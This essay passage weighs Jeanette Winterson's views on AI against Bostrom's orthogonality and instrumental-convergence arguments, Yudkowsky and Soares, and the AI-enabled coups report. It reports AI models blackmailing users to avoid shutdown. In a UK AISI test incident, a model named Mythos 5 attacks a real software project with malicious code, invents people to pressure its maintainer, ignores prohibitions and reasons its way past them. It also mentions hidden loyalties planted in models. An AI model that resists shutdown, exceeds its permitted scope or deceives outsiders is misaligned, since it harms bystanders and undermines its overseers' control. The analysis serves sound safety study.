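Winterson agrees with Bostrom up to this point. When she says that nobody can bribe AI with yachts or cocaine, she is describing a mind unlike a human one, and she expects it to behave better than we do. Bostrom doesn't share that expectation. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A highly intelligent machine could therefore lack our virtues as well as our vices.

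When Winterson predicts that AGI will look for "relatedness", she seems to assume something like the idea that a really intelligent machine would see that counting sand is pointless and that hurting people is wrong. Bostrom points to David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anybody to act without a desire, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if everyone who fully understood morality would act on it, a machine might plan superbly and lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

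In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Both philosophers are writing about what is possible. They show that the first superintelligence's intelligence is no reason to expect it to have good goals, but they don't show that its goals will be bad. Winterson needs a reason to expect good goals, and she hasn't offered one besides intelligence.

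### Why a sand-counter would resist the off switch

Bostrom's other main claim, the "instrumental convergence thesis", is that some things are useful for almost any goal. A machine can't finish counting sand if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, even if its makers gave it no wish to survive. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would then stop counting. More computers and electricity would help it count faster and check the total.

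None of this requires greed or hatred. Bostrom compares such aims to filling in a tax return, which people do only to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they want. A machine that nobody could bribe with land might still take land to house its computers, even if that harmed people.

The argument is weaker for a machine that has no fixed goal, or that does one job and stops. Bostrom himself notes that people often let their goals drift, and the goals of today's language models may be at least as changeable. The machine's abilities also matter, because a reason to resist being switched off is harmless in a system that can't act on it.

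There is some evidence that existing models can behave this way. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall that in experiments they reported a year earlier, models from across the industry would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The researchers had invented the scenarios, and the models had learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fight to avoid being shut down. Winterson could fairly say that the models were copying us again. That would explain where the blackmail came from, but it wouldn't make the blackmail less harmful to the user.

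### Nobody types in the goal

Engineers can't write a good goal directly into a modern AI system. If they could, the danger would be manageable. Instead, they have the system attempt huge numbers of tasks, reward the results they like, and let an automatic process adjust billions of internal numbers until the results improve. This produces a system that scores well in training, but they have to hope it will pursue what they wanted in situations the training didn't cover. The insecure-code experiment showed that a model's character can end up far from anything visible in its training data.

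Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this the central argument of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that companies grow AI systems more than they design them, and they compare training to evolution. Evolution favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet humans later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to depart just as far from what it was trained to do, with much worse results.

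Winterson thinks it matters enormously who builds the machines, and she wants to break the hold of a few rich companies. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, whether a greedy company built it or a kind one. Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain of this than most researchers who share the worry, but a reader can doubt their certainty and still accept that kindness in the builder would not be enough.

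### What Winterson has conceded

Winterson has several times raised the possibility that humans could lose out to machines. In a 2019 Guardian interview, she asked Lisa Allardice why something smarter than us would keep us. In *Frankissstein*, published the same year, Victor Stein declares, "The human race is not a best possible outcome." His opinion is not necessarily Winterson's. In *Frankissstein by Jeanette Winterson review*, Thomas-Corr (2019) points out that Ry, who narrates half the book, is enthralled by Victor but doesn't feel safe around him. Victor also imagines AI judging humanity, which Bostrom's sand-counting AI would have no reason to do.

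Two years later, in *12 Bytes*, Winterson wrote in her own voice. According to Thomas-Corr, she imagines that a new kind of intelligent life might control us, collaborate with us, keep us as pets or fence us off like the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park*. She also hopes to avoid the problem by merging with the machines, after which "the enemy won't be on the outside".

A merger would help only if it happened before we lost control of the machines and something decent in us survived it. Bostrom considers the related case of a digital mind copied from a human brain. He thinks it might inherit the person's motives, but he warns that the copying or later improvements could easily corrupt them.

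Winterson came closest to Bostrom's argument in October 2023, when she told readers of her *Free Your Mind* essay not to blame machines that solved the planet's problems by removing us. She meant this as a rebuke to humans, but it also describes how a machine with an admirable goal could destroy us. A machine told to repair the planet could remove humans because that was the most efficient method, even without any hostility toward them.

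That December, she warned in The Irish Times that AI may not stay in our control, but she has not said how people might lose control or what they could do to keep it.

Winterson may not think losing our place would be so terrible. In May 2025, in a conversation transcribed in UNSW Sydney's *The Art & Science of AI*, she imagined a future in which *Homo sapiens* would be "just another rung on the ladder" and our descendants would look back on the time "when we had bodies". If she would welcome wiser successors, part of her disagreement with the researchers is about what is worth preserving. But the outcome Bostrom describes would also rule out the successors she hopes for. A machine that covered the Earth in paperclips would have no compassion, and it would leave no one to enjoy freedom from the body.

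### Blame and cause

When Winterson says she is afraid of humans and not of technology, she doesn't separate who would be to blame for a disaster from what would cause the harm. Steam boilers in the Lancashire mills sometimes exploded. A coroner could reasonably blame an owner who had saved money on repairs, but the boiler still killed people. Blaming the owner didn't help engineers build a safe boiler, and even a conscientious owner needed to know how much pressure the metal could stand.

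If a superintelligence killed everyone, the people who built it would deserve the blame, and Yudkowsky and Soares would readily agree. Humans can therefore be entirely at fault for a disaster caused by a machine pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

Researchers' terms "misuse" and "misalignment" help to separate these questions. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for harmful ends, as when a government turns one on its critics. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its makers and users did not intend. Winterson's complaints about surveillance and the sex industry concern people whose machines do roughly what they ask. Her remedies, regulation and a wider conversation, suit that kind of harm because they could change what people ask for. But compassionate people would have as much trouble as Sam Altman in making sure that a superintelligence did what they asked.

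### The attack of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 can support both readings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the 122 runs described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real, public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

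Winterson could blame many people for this. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, staff had set up the task wrongly, so it appeared to the model to have no permitted solution. Nobody had told the model to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to stop it at once. UK AISI admits it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

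These are human failures, but not the kind Winterson usually describes. The testers were civil servants trying to find dangers before the public encountered them. They were careless in places, but nobody was getting rich or trying to dominate anyone. People also deserve some credit here, since a suspicious human stopped the attack.

The case for misalignment starts with the fact that nobody asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. The institute says deception emerged "as a by-product of pursuing the task", and that in some runs the model behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. The trade journalist Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, called the conduct "severe overreach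 and dishonesty".

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters, so it might have made an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once there were about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Yet when they let it go on with the task with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in all 25 trials.

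The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 trials. This result counts partly against both readings. A plain prohibition stopped the model most of the time, so the testers' failure to give one in July probably mattered a good deal. But a person who disobeyed such an order in three cases out of 25 would soon lose their job.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached the conclusion that suited it and found reasons afterwards. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave many bad arguments, all favouring the answer that would let it continue. In some replies it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was fake, though the date was correct. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured convenient conclusions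 over true ones. They call their evidence for this indirect because they don't know the details of Anthropic's training.

Winterson might recognise the behaviour, since people often talk themselves into things. She could add that humans chose to reward finished tasks, and her *Free Your Mind* essay warned about "the goals we set for the machines". She would be right that humans are to blame. But if the researchers' suspicion is correct, Anthropic wanted a model that finished its work and got one that would also attack a stranger to do so. That is misalignment, and it didn't require anyone to intend harm.

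The problem affected more than one model. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, though Astra usually said that the results were fabricated. A later version, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell whether these models behave better or just recognize tests more often.

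All this falls far short of human extinction. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, and according to UK AISI no model tried to break out of the test environment. The incident supports the claim that training doesn't reliably instil the intended limits, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a future system would seize power or resist its makers.

The institute has acted on both readings. It has tightened internet access and monitoring, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The institute has also studied why the model behaved as it did, because companies increasingly give models long tasks without human supervision. Winterson's view would lead an investigator to fix the test environment, but not to study the model's behaviour.

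### People who might seize power

Some researchers of extreme risk think AI could be dangerous without acting on its own. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to take over a country. In the past, anyone planning a coup has needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part, but advanced AI could do their work. The report considers leaders who replace staff with AI systems loyal only to themselves, insiders who build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, and a few people who keep the most powerful capabilities for their own use.

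This is very close to Winterson's fear of a small, secretive group, and it gives her a better argument than any she has made. She objected to sex dolls because they can't say no. A robot army that couldn't say no would be far more dangerous. Alignment in the narrow sense of obedience would make it worse, since the machines would do exactly what the plotters intended. Her question "what values?" matters here because somebody has to decide which orders a machine should refuse.

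Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to adopt rules against helping with coups, to let more than a few people use the strongest systems, and to have auditors check models for secret loyalties. Winterson would probably support the first two. The audits depend on alignment research, because finding a loyalty someone has hidden in a model takes much the same methods as finding a goal that arose by accident.
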